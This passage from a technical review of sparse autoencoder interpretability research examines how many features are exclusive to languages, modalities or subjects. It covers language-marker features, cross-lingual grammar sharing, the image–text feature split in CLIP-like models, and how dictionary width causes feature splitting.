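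One explanation is that early layers mostly represent individual words or sounds, which many domains share, while late layers prepare a specific output. However, the measures differ, and the overlap within a domain in Gemma does not show whether features are exclusive to that domain. Robot control seems to follow a different pattern. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) examined a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In the part that generates the movements, the highest-scoring features differed more between events at layer 17 than at earlier layers. The researchers suggest that features become more event-specific closer to the output.

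The breadth of a domain also affects whether features appear specific to it. *Domain Restriction* tested a method for recognising requests outside a chosen set of topics. The method worked well on several datasets with broad classes. With the smaller of two Gemma models, it worked poorly on a dataset of 150 specific kinds of request, from banking queries to mechanical instructions. The researchers concluded that many of the 150 kinds activated overlapping features. However, the method kept only the ten strongest features in each layer, so it may have missed narrower ones.

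Some narrow categories have their own features. Aparin and colleagues found individual features that identified laughter, sighs and sneezing, but none that reliably identified animal sounds, a much more varied class. Protein families, which are also narrow, account for most of *RumiFold*'s labelled features.

How broad a domain is may therefore matter less than whether its inputs share a distinctive pattern. Members of a protein family share stretches of sequence, and laughter has a recognisable rhythm, whereas two kinds of banking request may use nearly the same words. Testing this would require applying one criterion to one dictionary over nested domains, such as all music, guitar music and a single guitar technique, with the same number of recordings at each level.

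## How many features belong to a single language?

Languages offer a cleaner test of specialisation than subjects or tasks. A medical text differs from a recipe in topic, vocabulary and phrasing, but a sentence and its translation mean nearly the same thing. If a feature fires on a sentence but not its translation, the topic is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers therefore use parallel texts, collections of the same sentences in many languages. FLORES, a widely used collection, covers more than 200 languages.

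Karne's English sentences shared far more features with their Russian paraphrases than with unrelated Russian sentences, so meaning affects which features fire. The question is how many of the remaining features respond to the language itself.

### A handful per layer

Deng and colleagues ran 100 FLORES sentences in each of ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries for the residual stream. They ranked features by difference in mean activation. In most languages the top feature scored far above the next, and in some the second also stood out. This ranking doesn't count the features that belong to a language, but the steep drop suggests that each layer has only one or two strong markers per language.

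Andrylie and colleagues counted 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B across 15 languages and 16 layers, an average of 36 per language, or just over two per language in each layer. The number varies by language, with 13 for German and 26 for Russian, for example.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found similarly few with a method that needs text in only one language. To find features for Polish, it works like this:

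1. Take 100 Polish sentences. For each one, make a random sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens from the model's whole vocabulary.
2. Run the sentences and the random sequences through the model, and record which features fire at least once in each.
3. Keep the features that fire in every Polish sentence.
4. Discard those that also fire in every random sequence.

Many of the features that remain after the third step respond to punctuation, spacing or almost anything, rather than to Polish in particular. One that Wong and colleagues examined fires on 88% of tokens. Random sequences also contain punctuation and spaces, so these features fire there too, and the fourth step removes them. For example, if 200 features fired in every Polish sentence and 197 of them also fired in every random sequence, the fourth step would leave three.

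In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the filter removed nearly all the candidates and typically left fewer than five features per language, or about 0.01% of the layer's dictionary. The number stabilized once the sample reached about 100 sentences. It also changed little when a feature had to fire in only 80% of sequences instead of all of them.

The filter never compares one language with another, so a feature that fires on all Romance languages could pass as a Portuguese feature. Wong and colleagues checked the strongest feature for each of five languages and found that all but the English one barely fired on the other four. But the five were English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, which include only one Romance language and one Slavic language. Related languages can share a feature, as one of Deng and colleagues' top French features also ranked near the top for Spanish.

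| Study | Model | What a feature must do | Features per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Have a higher mean activation in one language than in the others | One or two stand out in each layer (ranking only) |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Fire often throughout one language, and less than half as often in every other | 36 on average over 16 layers |
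| Wong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Fire in every sentence, but not in every random sequence | Usually fewer than 5 in one layer |

All three methods favour features that fire throughout a language, so they find language markers. A feature that fires only on the word *pluie* is confined to French, but it would not fire in most French sentences, so it would fail the second and third tests. It would also rank low in the first unless it fired very strongly. There could be far more of these rare features than markers, and none of the studies counts them. The small numbers in the table are therefore not estimates of how many features are exclusive to a language.

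### Why English has the fewest

In LangFIR's analysis, English had fewer language-specific features than the other languages, and its strongest one was barely active even on English text. English also had the fewest language-specific features of the 15 languages that Andrylie and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 models.

Wong and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English tie their representations of general concepts to English. A feature for plurals might then serve both English and other languages, leaving few features specific to English. Andrylie and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is how the SAE was trained. About 74% of the documents used to train their Llama dictionaries were in English, so the SAE may have learned many narrow English features, each firing too rarely to pass a test that requires activation on more than 10% of tokens. Even the English features that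 passed are somewhat narrow. In the last layer, one responds to conversational fragments and another to the dates, lists and references of formal writing.

The other languages in that training data fit the second explanation. German, Spanish, French and Italian made up the remaining 26%, and all four have fewer language-specific features than the languages outside the data. LangFIR's filter may be a third cause. If the model's vocabulary contains many English words, random sequences will activate some English features, and the filter will discard them.

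English has few features of its own if the features that represent it also represent general concepts, but many if the SAE has split English finely. Lowering the firing threshold or training a dictionary on equal amounts of each language would help distinguish these explanations.

### Removing the markers

Both Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues tested their features by directional ablation, which removes whatever part of an activation vector x lies along a feature's direction d:

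x′ = x − (d · x)d, where d has length 1

Both studies removed the top two features for a language, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The loss rose much more for the target language than for others. English was again the exception in LangFIR, where removing the English features had almost no effect.

In some layers, removing both French features at once hurt French more than the sum of their separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. One explanation is that the two French features are partial substitutes, so French text is badly harmed only when both are gone. Spanish was also noticeably harmed in some layers, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the feature it shares with French.

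Andrylie and colleagues used a blunter intervention. They suppressed all of a language's features in every layer at once, subtracting at every token each feature's direction multiplied by a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activation. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With the fraction at 0.1, suppressing the Portuguese features raised Portuguese perplexity by 484, from 28, and no other language's by more than 11. The Russian features were much less selective. Suppressing them raised Russian perplexity by 1.0 and Bulgarian by 1.5, although the model predicted the two languages about equally well before the intervention.

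The selectivity also broke down on a reasoning test with two possible answers per question. At a fraction of 0.2, suppressing the Portuguese features cut accuracy on the English questions from 81% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Suppressing the French features did not change French accuracy. When the researchers left the first and last few layers out of the suppression, suppressing the Portuguese features lowered English accuracy only to 79% and Portuguese accuracy from 66% to 60%.

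Subtracting a fixed amount at every token may cause much of the damage to English, because it pushes English activations into a range that is rare for the model, even where the Portuguese features are inactive. Directional ablation has little effect on activations with no component along the feature's direction, so it is the better test of whether a language depends on a feature. Its results support the claim that the markers matter mainly to their own language.

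### Adding them

Adding a marker can switch the language a model writes in. Wong and colleagues asked models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, and added the direction of the LangFIR features at one layer. They scored the results by multiplying the share of answers in the intended language by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Averaged over 12 languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.5 without the added direction, 23.4 with it, and 34.7 when the prompt named the language instead.

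A single feature produced most of the effect. When the researchers skipped the random-token filter, the share of answers in the intended language fell about 18-fold, so the filter separates markers from features that merely fire often. The method failed for some languages. With Llama, it scored 2.7 for Dutch and 4.5 for Vietnamese, while a simpler method based on the difference between average activations in two languages scored 23.7 and 19.7. The activations evidently contained language information that the selected features did not capture.

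### Grammar and meaning shared across languages

The evidence that languages share features comes from looking at which features carry a particular concept. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. It used Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for those 23 languages.

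For each property and language, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect the property from activations in the model's middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the probe's output and kept the top 32. For the same property, the sets for two languages shared up to about 21 features, or 50% of the distinct features across both sets. Chance cannot account for this, because two random sets of 32 would share only about one feature even if there were just 1,000 candidates. One feature was among the most influential for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

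Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages, and monolingual if it was in the top 32 for only one. Removing the multilingual features from Llama-3-8B's activations cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter cut it to 64%. Removing the monolingual features lowered accuracy less.

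That comparison probably favours the multilingual features, because a feature with a strong influence is more likely to reach the top 32 in several languages. The monolingual group may therefore contain weaker features, and a fair control would match the two groups for influence. The test also measures what a probe can extract from the activations, which may differ from what the model uses. To address this, the researchers set a single shared feature to an extreme value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed one grammatical property, such as present tense to past, without affecting others, although one feature was not enough to change some properties.

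Languages share features for more than grammar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, is asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness become active. These lead to a concept of largeness, which the model expresses in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

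The ratio alone does not show how common sharing is, since 40% against 20% and 4% against 2% give the same ratio. Anthropic attributes the difference to scale, but any difference in width or sparsity between the two models' dictionaries could account for part of it.

Scale made little difference in a comparison of two Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five models solve school mathematics problems separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six, and trained an SAE with 128 active features per token on its written reasoning. Their measure is the share of those 128 features that are active in both of two languages, at the same distance from the end of the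 reasoning:

| Model | Features shared between two languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

Llama's 4–6% overlap is low but above chance, since two random sets of 128 from its 12,288 features would share only about 1%. The models also wrote their reasoning afresh in each language, so 100 tokens from the end, one answer might be at an addition step while another was still at a multiplication step. The measure can therefore miss features that both answers use at different points. Gemma's 90% could reflect a shared way of reasoning or a dictionary with few live features. If only 142 were live, two random sets of 128 would also share about 90%.

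Overlap is also weak evidence that a feature has the same function in both languages. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang took the features active in both, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. Values from the same problem in another language usually changed the prediction less than values from a different problem, which suggests that the shared features represent some of the problem's content.

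They then trained a second kind of SAE, which was rewarded for using similar features when the same problem appeared in different languages. This SAE made the activations of different languages look more alike in nearly every layer tested. The disturbance per shared feature fell in all 25 Qwen layers, but in only 7 of 17 Llama layers and none of Gemma's 16. A dictionary can therefore be trained to show more sharing without making the shared features more interchangeable.

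### How a few markers fit with widespread sharing

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different features. Suppose 50 features are active on a French token, and two of them mark the language. The equivalent English token could share the other 48, and the two markers would still distinguish the languages. The translation experiment is consistent with this, since adding one or a few features changed the output language while often preserving enough of the sentence for a recognisable translation.

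Real overlaps are lower than this example suggests. Karne found an overlap of 0.39 for paraphrases. If each text had 50 active features, about 28 of them would be shared and 22 would differ, far more than a few markers can explain. Some of the 22 may respond to particular words, and others to groups of related languages. Andrylie and colleagues assigned some features to several languages, and among these, the sets for related languages, such as Russian and Bulgarian, overlapped most.

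In Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by nine or more languages lie mostly in the early and middle layers, while those specific to one language or shared by two to eight lie mostly in the middle and late layers. This suggests that the model converts different languages into a common form and later converts the result into the output language. In the Qwen models, however, sharing kept rising towards the late layers. The task may explain the difference, because the Qwen measurements came from near the end of each solution, where the solutions in all six languages were approaching the same numerical answer.

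### Scripts, vocabulary and training data

Parallel texts have the same meaning but can be written in different scripts. Korean, Thai and Japanese have scripts that no other language in these studies uses, so a feature that detects Korean letters would count as a Korean feature even if it represented nothing else about the language. Russian and Bulgarian share an alphabet, which may be one reason suppressing the Russian features also hurt performance on Bulgarian.

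Deng and colleagues found evidence that markers respond to more than spelling. They placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish feature was more active on these nouns than when the nouns stood alone, and the French or Korean feature was less active. The effect was larger for French than for Korean, and larger in deeper layers. The nouns were spelled the same in both cases, so spelling cannot explain the difference.

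This result also shows that whether a feature counts as strictly exclusive to one language can depend on how the analyst labels the text. A Spanish feature that fires on a Korean noun in a Spanish sentence counts as exclusive if the analyst labels the whole sentence as Spanish, but not if the analyst labels each token by its own language.

Names and shared word parts also make it harder to assign features to a single language. One feature that Andrylie and colleagues classed as Turkish fires more strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. A feature classed as Russian fires on both the Cyrillic and Latin spellings of a Russian chess player's name in a German sentence. This and other Russian features led a classifier based on feature counts to label the sentence as Russian.

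Automatic descriptions can also mislead in the other direction. One Thai feature is described as "Thailand", but it had to fire in at least 98% of the Thai examples to pass the filter, and few of those examples can have mentioned the country, so the description must reflect only the feature's strongest firings.

Uneven training data can distort the evidence for sharing as well as the counts. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their dictionaries mostly on English text. They checked that the dictionaries also reconstructed other languages well, but an SAE trained on little Polish may reuse English features for Polish grammar instead of learning separate ones. Some of the sharing could then come from the dictionary instead of the model.

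A dictionary trained on equal amounts of each language would reduce this problem. Serbian could help separate the effect of a language from that of its alphabet, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. If a feature fired on a Serbian text in both scripts, but not on Russian or Croatian, spelling would be unlikely to explain it. Croatian would be the harder test because it uses the Latin alphabet and shares most of its vocabulary with Serbian.

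## Why do dictionaries for images and text look almost completely divided?

A sentence and its translation share many features. A photograph and its caption can also mean much the same thing, but in the dictionaries that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained, almost every feature fires for only one of the two. No other study covered so far found such a complete division. Much of the division seems to come from how SAEs represent the activations, so it is weaker evidence than it appears about which concepts the models share between images and text.

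### Image features and text features

Papadimitriou and colleagues studied four vision-language models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Each turns a picture or a piece of text into a single vector, called an embedding, and places pictures near captions that fit them. CLIP, for example, has separate encoders for pictures and text, and only their outputs share a space. The researchers trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

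In all four models, the modality scores (the share of a feature's mean activation that comes from images) are concentrated at 0 and 1, with a smaller cluster around ½. Features that rarely fire could produce some of the extreme scores by chance, but they could not produce the overall pattern, which becomes sharper when features are weighted by their energy. Almost all the energy belongs to features that fire only for images or only for text.

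The division also reappears when the SAE is retrained. Across five SigLIP2 dictionaries with different random starts, matched features had an average similarity of only 0.16, but the 512 with the most energy reached 0.92. This rules out a single random start as the cause, but not a training method that favours separate features, because every run would share that bias.

The number of image and text features found in the same model depends on the dictionary's training data. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. Dictionaries had more features for a modality when the mixture contained more of it, but the high-energy features stayed much the same.

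### Exclusive features with nearly neutral directions

Even if a feature fires only for images, its direction may not encode "this is an image". Papadimitriou and colleagues tested how well each feature's direction separates images from text by measuring every embedding along that direction and using the result to guess whether the input was an image or text. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Many of the highest-energy features scored close to 1, but a substantial number of features scored close to 0.5, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so their directions are nearly perpendicular to those that encode modality.

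These features can still be exclusive because an SAE keeps only the strongest activations, so a small difference in strength can decide whether a feature fires at all. Suppose pictures of dogs measure 0.30 along a "dog" direction, captions about dogs measure 0.24, and a feature needs 0.27 to be kept. The dog feature then fires only for the pictures, even though the direction is almost useless for telling images from text, because other pictures and captions measure about zero.

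The researchers also looked for pairs of features that connect the two modalities. Their bridge score for image feature i and text feature j is:

B_ij = (average of z_i × z_j over matching pairs) × (cosine similarity of the two directions)

Here z_i is the first feature's activation on the picture, and z_j is the second's on the caption. If both features have an activation of 1 on the same 10% of picture-caption pairs, never fire together otherwise, and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the score is 0.05. High scores link an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of text features for related descriptions, and a text feature for bananas to several image features for bananas on tables or in people's hands. The score is higher for features that fire often and strongly, so it is better for finding related features like these than for estimating how many concepts images and text share.

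### One concept, two directions

The bridges suggest that a single concept may have an image feature and a text feature. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, explain why this would happen. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. For each of 65 object categories from COCO, they then found the feature in each SAE that best detected it. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two features' directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the two are related but far from identical.

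Part of that distance may come from imprecise estimates. The best image detector for a category might respond to the category's usual surroundings, while the best text detector responds to its name. Features also change when an SAE is retrained. In a separate comparison of features that tended to fire together, Lee and colleagues found average distances of 0.168 between two image SAEs, 0.170 between two text SAEs and 0.560 between an image SAE and a text SAE. When they kept only pairs in which both features were among the 5% most stable across training runs, the distance between image and text fell to about 0.27.

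The difference between modalities therefore seems real, but 0.5 may be too high for well-estimated features. The difference may also vary by concept. Lee and colleagues suggest that training aligns common concepts more closely than rare ones, because common concepts contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs.

A two-dimensional example shows what an SAE does with such a concept. Let the concept be "dog", and let its image and text directions be 60 degrees apart:

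image: (0.866, 0.5)  
text: (0.866, −0.5)

Suppose the SAE has two features but can use only one per input. It can give each direction its own feature. The picture has a value of 1.0 along the image feature and 0.5 along the text feature, so the SAE keeps the image feature and reconstructs the picture exactly. It does the same for the caption with the text feature. Both features are then perfectly exclusive, even though the network has only one concept and both modalities share it.

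With only one feature, the best direction is halfway between the two, at (1, 0). Both inputs activate it at 0.866, so both reconstructions are (0.866, 0). Each is off by 0.5 in the second coordinate, which gives a squared error of 0.25. In general, if ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, the error per input is (1 − ρ)/2. The shared feature has a modality score of exactly ½, so the same concept would now count as fully shared.

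Lee and colleagues extend this to n concepts, each with an image direction and a text direction. If the dictionary has at least 2n features, reconstruction is best when every direction has its own feature. If it has fewer, some directions must share a feature, and the best arrangement tends to merge the directions with the smallest angles between them.

Narrowing a dictionary does not reliably make it share concepts across modalities, because it may merge two concepts within one modality instead. Suppose the image directions for "jet" and "fighter" are 20 degrees apart, while each concept's image and text directions are 60 degrees apart. Merging the two image directions adds a total error of 1 − cos 20°, or 0.06, compared with 0.5 for merging the image and text directions for "jet". A dictionary that is one feature short will therefore merge the image directions for "jet" and "fighter" and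 still keep images apart from text.

The proof assumes that concepts occur independently and so rarely that an input seldom contains more than one, and that the SAE uses a single feature per input. It also describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. In tests on artificial data, Lee and colleagues gave an SAE 8,192 features for 3,072 directions, more than enough to give each direction its own. The SAE still tended to merge a concept's image and text directions when they were close. Dead features may be one reason, since they leave the SAE with fewer usable features.

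### Rewarding shared features

If reconstruction favours separate features, one remedy is to reward the SAE for sharing them. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, trained on matching pairs and added this penalty, where z is the picture's list of feature activations and w is the caption's:

penalty = λ × (sum over features of √(z_i² + w_i²))

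In the dog example, two separate features have a penalty of 2λ, since each contributes √(1² + 0²). One shared feature has a penalty of 1.22λ, but it adds 0.5 to the total reconstruction error. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss than separate features once λ exceeds about 0.65. Above 1.22, switching the concept off gives the lowest loss.

Kaushik and colleagues also disabled the same random subset of features for both members of each pair during training, so the SAE could use only the remaining features to encode either one. On CLIP embeddings, this produced more features that fired for both modalities and fewer dead ones. To test whether matching inputs now had similar features, they classified pictures by comparing their active features with those for each class name. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, rose from 66% with an ordinary SAE to 84%, compared with 92% for the original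 embeddings. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, it rose only from 30% to 37%, far below the 69% for the original embeddings.

The division also appears between music and text. Ordinary SAEs learned many one-sided features from CLAP, a model that places music and text in a shared space, and the same remedy reduced their number.

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that if a completely divided dictionary can describe a set of aligned pairs, another dictionary can give every pair some overlap. However, the second dictionary has one extra feature for every pair, so the proof doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size can share its features without losing accuracy.

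Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, assumed that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and text. They added a small reward for giving matching pairs similar feature activations. Across six vision-language models, most features then fired for both images and text, while a few high-energy features fired for only one and acted as general markers for "image" or "text".

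This contradicts the view that features are one-sided and joined by bridges. Dhimoïla and colleagues estimated how much shared and one-sided features each contributed to the alignment between matching pairs in CLIP. Shared features contributed about a third as much as one-sided features without the reward, and about four times as much with it. The embeddings were the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from the dictionary.

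Removing the one-sided features barely affected the search for matching pictures and captions in five of the six models, but it did more harm in the smaller CLIP model. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, with explained variance falling from 0.859 to 0.837 in that model and changing less in the others. However, the result depends on the size of the reward, and too large a reward produces degenerate features.

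A reward for sharing could also create shared features that correspond to nothing in the network. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for this on artificial data. When the image and text directions of each concept differed, the reward did not change how well the SAE recovered the true features. When they were identical, the SAE recovered the pattern of activity much better with the reward (0.52 against 0.29 on a measure of matching accuracy). This is reassuring for small rewards, but Lee and colleagues calculate that a large enough reward would merge the directions even if they differed. In the dog example, this would happen at a weight of 0.67.

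### Matching features after training

Lee and colleagues prefer to leave the directions alone. They train separate SAEs for images and text, measure how strongly each image feature's activations correlate with each text feature's on matching pairs, and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Matched features then receive the same number. They compared this method with three alternatives, using CLIP embeddings and the same total number of SAE parameters:

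| Method | Reconstruction error | Searches that ranked a correct caption first | Categories with matching image and text features (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 16 |
| One SAE, reward for similar activations | 0.091 | 4.7% | 18 |
| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 29 |

The second row does not fully test the method that Dhimoïla and colleagues used, because they combined the reward with a different kind of encoder. Separate SAEs did best on all three measures, but they need matching pairs, and 36 of the 65 categories still had no match. With a larger model, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, they also classified fewer ImageNet pictures correctly than a single ordinary SAE did (42% compared with 51%).

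One-to-one matching may also be too rigid. In a single-run comparison, a method that could combine several features ranked a correct caption first in 25.5% of searches, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one matching. This result fits the surfboard example, where one image feature corresponds to several text features.

SAEs trained separately on images and text cannot show how many features are exclusive to one modality. Before matching, every feature is exclusive because its SAE was trained on only one modality. Matching then assigns a partner to nearly every live feature, so an analyst would have to decide how strong a correlation must be to count as a real match.

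### Encoding one feature at a time

The dog example also has a solution that needs neither a reward nor separate SAEs. One feature points along (1, 0) for "dog", another along (0, 1) for "image", and a third along (0, −1) for "text". The picture is then 0.866 of "dog" plus 0.5 of "image", and the caption is 0.866 of "dog" plus 0.5 of "text". Both reconstructions are exact, and both use the same dog feature.

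This solution uses two active features per input instead of one, but if 1,000 concepts all differed between images and text by the same offset, the dictionary would need only 1,002 features instead of 2,000. Such a dictionary would resemble the ones Dhimoïla and colleagues found, with many shared features and a few strong markers. However, a constant offset is probably not the whole difference. Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs, each of which could absorb such an offset in its own b, and the directions still differed.

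An encoder called matching pursuit seems better at finding solutions of this kind. An ordinary SAE measures the input along every feature's direction at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE that works in steps:

1. Measure the input along every feature's direction.
2. Select the feature with the largest value.
3. Subtract that feature's contribution from the input.
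4. Repeat with what is left.

For the dog picture, the encoder would select "dog" at 0.866, leaving (0, 0.5), and then select "image". In real embeddings, the markers are often stronger than the concepts. Costa and colleagues suggest that once the encoder subtracts what is specific to images or text, what remains of a picture is more like what remains of its caption, so the same features can describe both.

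Costa and colleagues tested the matching pursuit encoder on the same four models and on COCO. Ordinary SAEs again produced modality scores near 0 and 1, while matching pursuit produced a much flatter distribution, with many features in the middle. It also reconstructed embeddings better for a given number of active features. However, Costa and colleagues do not present it as a generally superior SAE. It picks the best feature at each step without looking ahead, so it may miss a better combination, and the directions in its dictionaries overlap more with one another.

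### Exclusive features and exclusive concepts

A concept is exclusive to images if the network represents it for images and has no counterpart for text. In the divided dictionary, each dog feature is exclusive to one domain, even though the network represents dogs in both. To show that a concept is exclusive, an analyst would also have to check that the other domain has no counterpart, meaning a feature that fires on matching inputs, points in a similar direction and has a similar effect when changed.

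Some concepts in images or text probably have no counterpart in the other. Dhimoïla and colleagues found image-only features for badly cropped pictures and text-only features for patterns of names. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that such differences are useful and not simply failures of alignment. Without using an SAE, they sorted the 1,024 coordinates of a CLIP embedding by whether pictures or captions produced larger values. Deleting the 426 image-dominated coordinates lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%. Deleting the text-dominated coordinates lowered accuracy on a text task by three points, compared with two points for deleting random ones. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so CLIP's own coordinates divide far less cleanly than its SAE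 features.

The near-complete division may not extend to models that generate text about pictures. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using image patches and text tokens together. They report that patches and tokens do not activate separate sets of features, though they give no distribution of modality scores. In this model, both pass through the same layers, whereas CLIP has separate encoders for pictures and text.

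Subjects within text are closer to the Qwen case. A language model processes medicine and law with the same weights, so a concept such as "payment" is less likely to have different directions in the two subjects. Brinkmann and colleagues also found the same grammatical features in many languages, which shows that one feature can serve several domains of text. The same mechanism could still operate on a smaller scale. If "payment" had slightly different directions in medical and legal text, a large enough dictionary could give it two features, and both would pass a strict test of exclusivity. Some of the features behind Luthra's 6.2% could have arisen this way.

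An analyst could check this by training separate SAEs on medical and legal text. Texts on different subjects don't come in matched pairs, as images and captions or translations do, but labelled passages could be used instead, as object categories were for images. In each SAE, the analyst would find the feature that best detects payments, then measure the angle between the two features' directions. Two SAEs trained on different samples of medical text would provide a baseline. If the medical and legal directions were no further apart than the two medical ones, there would be no sign that "payment" needs a separate feature for each subject.

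## How do dictionary size, sparsity and training data change the exclusive share?

Even if "payment" had the same direction in medical and legal text, a dictionary could give it a separate feature in each. Training rewards an SAE for having few features active at once, and it can do this by learning features for combinations, such as "payment in a legal text". A wider dictionary has room for more of these combined features.

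### Why one "the" becomes two

The standard example of feature splitting is the word "the". A narrow dictionary might have one feature that fires on every "the", while a wider one has a feature for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The wider dictionary has replaced a feature shared between the two subjects with features exclusive to each, even though the network is the same.

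A toy model from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, shows why this happens. Suppose half the tokens in a sample come from mathematics and half from physics, and 6% of the tokens in each subject are "the". Let A be the direction for "the" and B the direction for "mathematics". Two different dictionaries can then reconstruct every token exactly:

- The general dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B. Both fire on a "the" in mathematics.
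- The split dictionary has one feature for "the" in physics, one for every other word in mathematics, and one for "the" in mathematics, which points along A + B. No two of them ever fire together.

If p_A and p_B are the shares of tokens with A and with B, and p_AB is the share with both, the average number of active features per token is:

general: p_A + p_B = 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.56  
split: p_A + p_B − p_AB = 0.56 − 0.03 = 0.53

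The split dictionary is always sparser, by exactly the rate at which A and B occur together. It also has a lower L1 penalty. If A and B are perpendicular and have length 1, the combined feature needs an activation of √2, about 1.41, while the two general features need a total of 2. The advantage of splitting is even greater in a top-k SAE with k = 1, because the general dictionary could use only one of its two features and so could not reconstruct "the" in mathematics.

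One of the two features in the general dictionary is exclusive to a subject, compared with all three in the split dictionary. The exclusive share rises from 50% to 100%, although the network is the same.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature activations. A feature that fires on a share p of tokens takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per token. In this example, the general dictionary needs 1.33 bits and the split one 1.39, so the criterion favors the general features. It favors splitting when A and B occur together much more often than chance would predict. The researchers also consider a split desirable when it marks a real distinction. Their example of a wasteful split is a dictionary with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

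They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared settings that gave the same reconstruction error. Very sparse, wide dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits, while dictionaries with more active features and fewer entries had features that looked like small fragments of digits. The dictionary with the shortest description length had features for pen strokes that several digits share. If each digit were a domain, the whole-digit features would be much closer to exclusive than the stroke features, at the same reconstruction error.

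Feature absorption is a related problem in which the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" direction already includes "starts with L", the SAE can leave the general feature off whenever the word is "lion" and so use one fewer active feature.

Absorption can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a "payment" feature fires in legal texts, and almost every payment in the medical texts is a co-payment. If a "co-payment" feature absorbs the general one, "payment" will seem to belong to law alone. Testing on more medical texts of the same kind would barely help, because the general feature would not fire on their co-payments either. More training data may not help much. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens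 often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

### Wider dictionaries have rarer features

*Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes a series in which only the width changes. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) doubled the width five times, from 16,384 to 524,288 features, with the sparsity penalty fixed, and measured how often each feature fired over 20,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Most firing rates fell as the dictionary grew, but a cluster of features still fired extremely often.

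Some fall in the average firing rate is unavoidable as the dictionary widens. About 50 features were active per token in this comparison, so the average rate was about 0.31% in the narrowest dictionary and 0.0095% in the widest.

Features in wider dictionaries fire less often, which raises the exclusive share expected by chance. Suppose every feature fires at its dictionary's average rate regardless of domain, and an analyst samples 1,000 independent tokens from each of four domains. In the narrowest dictionary, a feature would fire about 12 times in total, and only 0.04% of live features would pass the strict test. In the widest, a feature would fire 0.4 times on average, and 86% of live features would pass. The contrast would be less extreme in practice because firing rates vary within a dictionary, but exclusive shares at two widths are still comparable only if each has its own chance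 baseline. The analyst would need 32 times as many tokens to give features in the widest dictionary as many firings as those in the narrowest.

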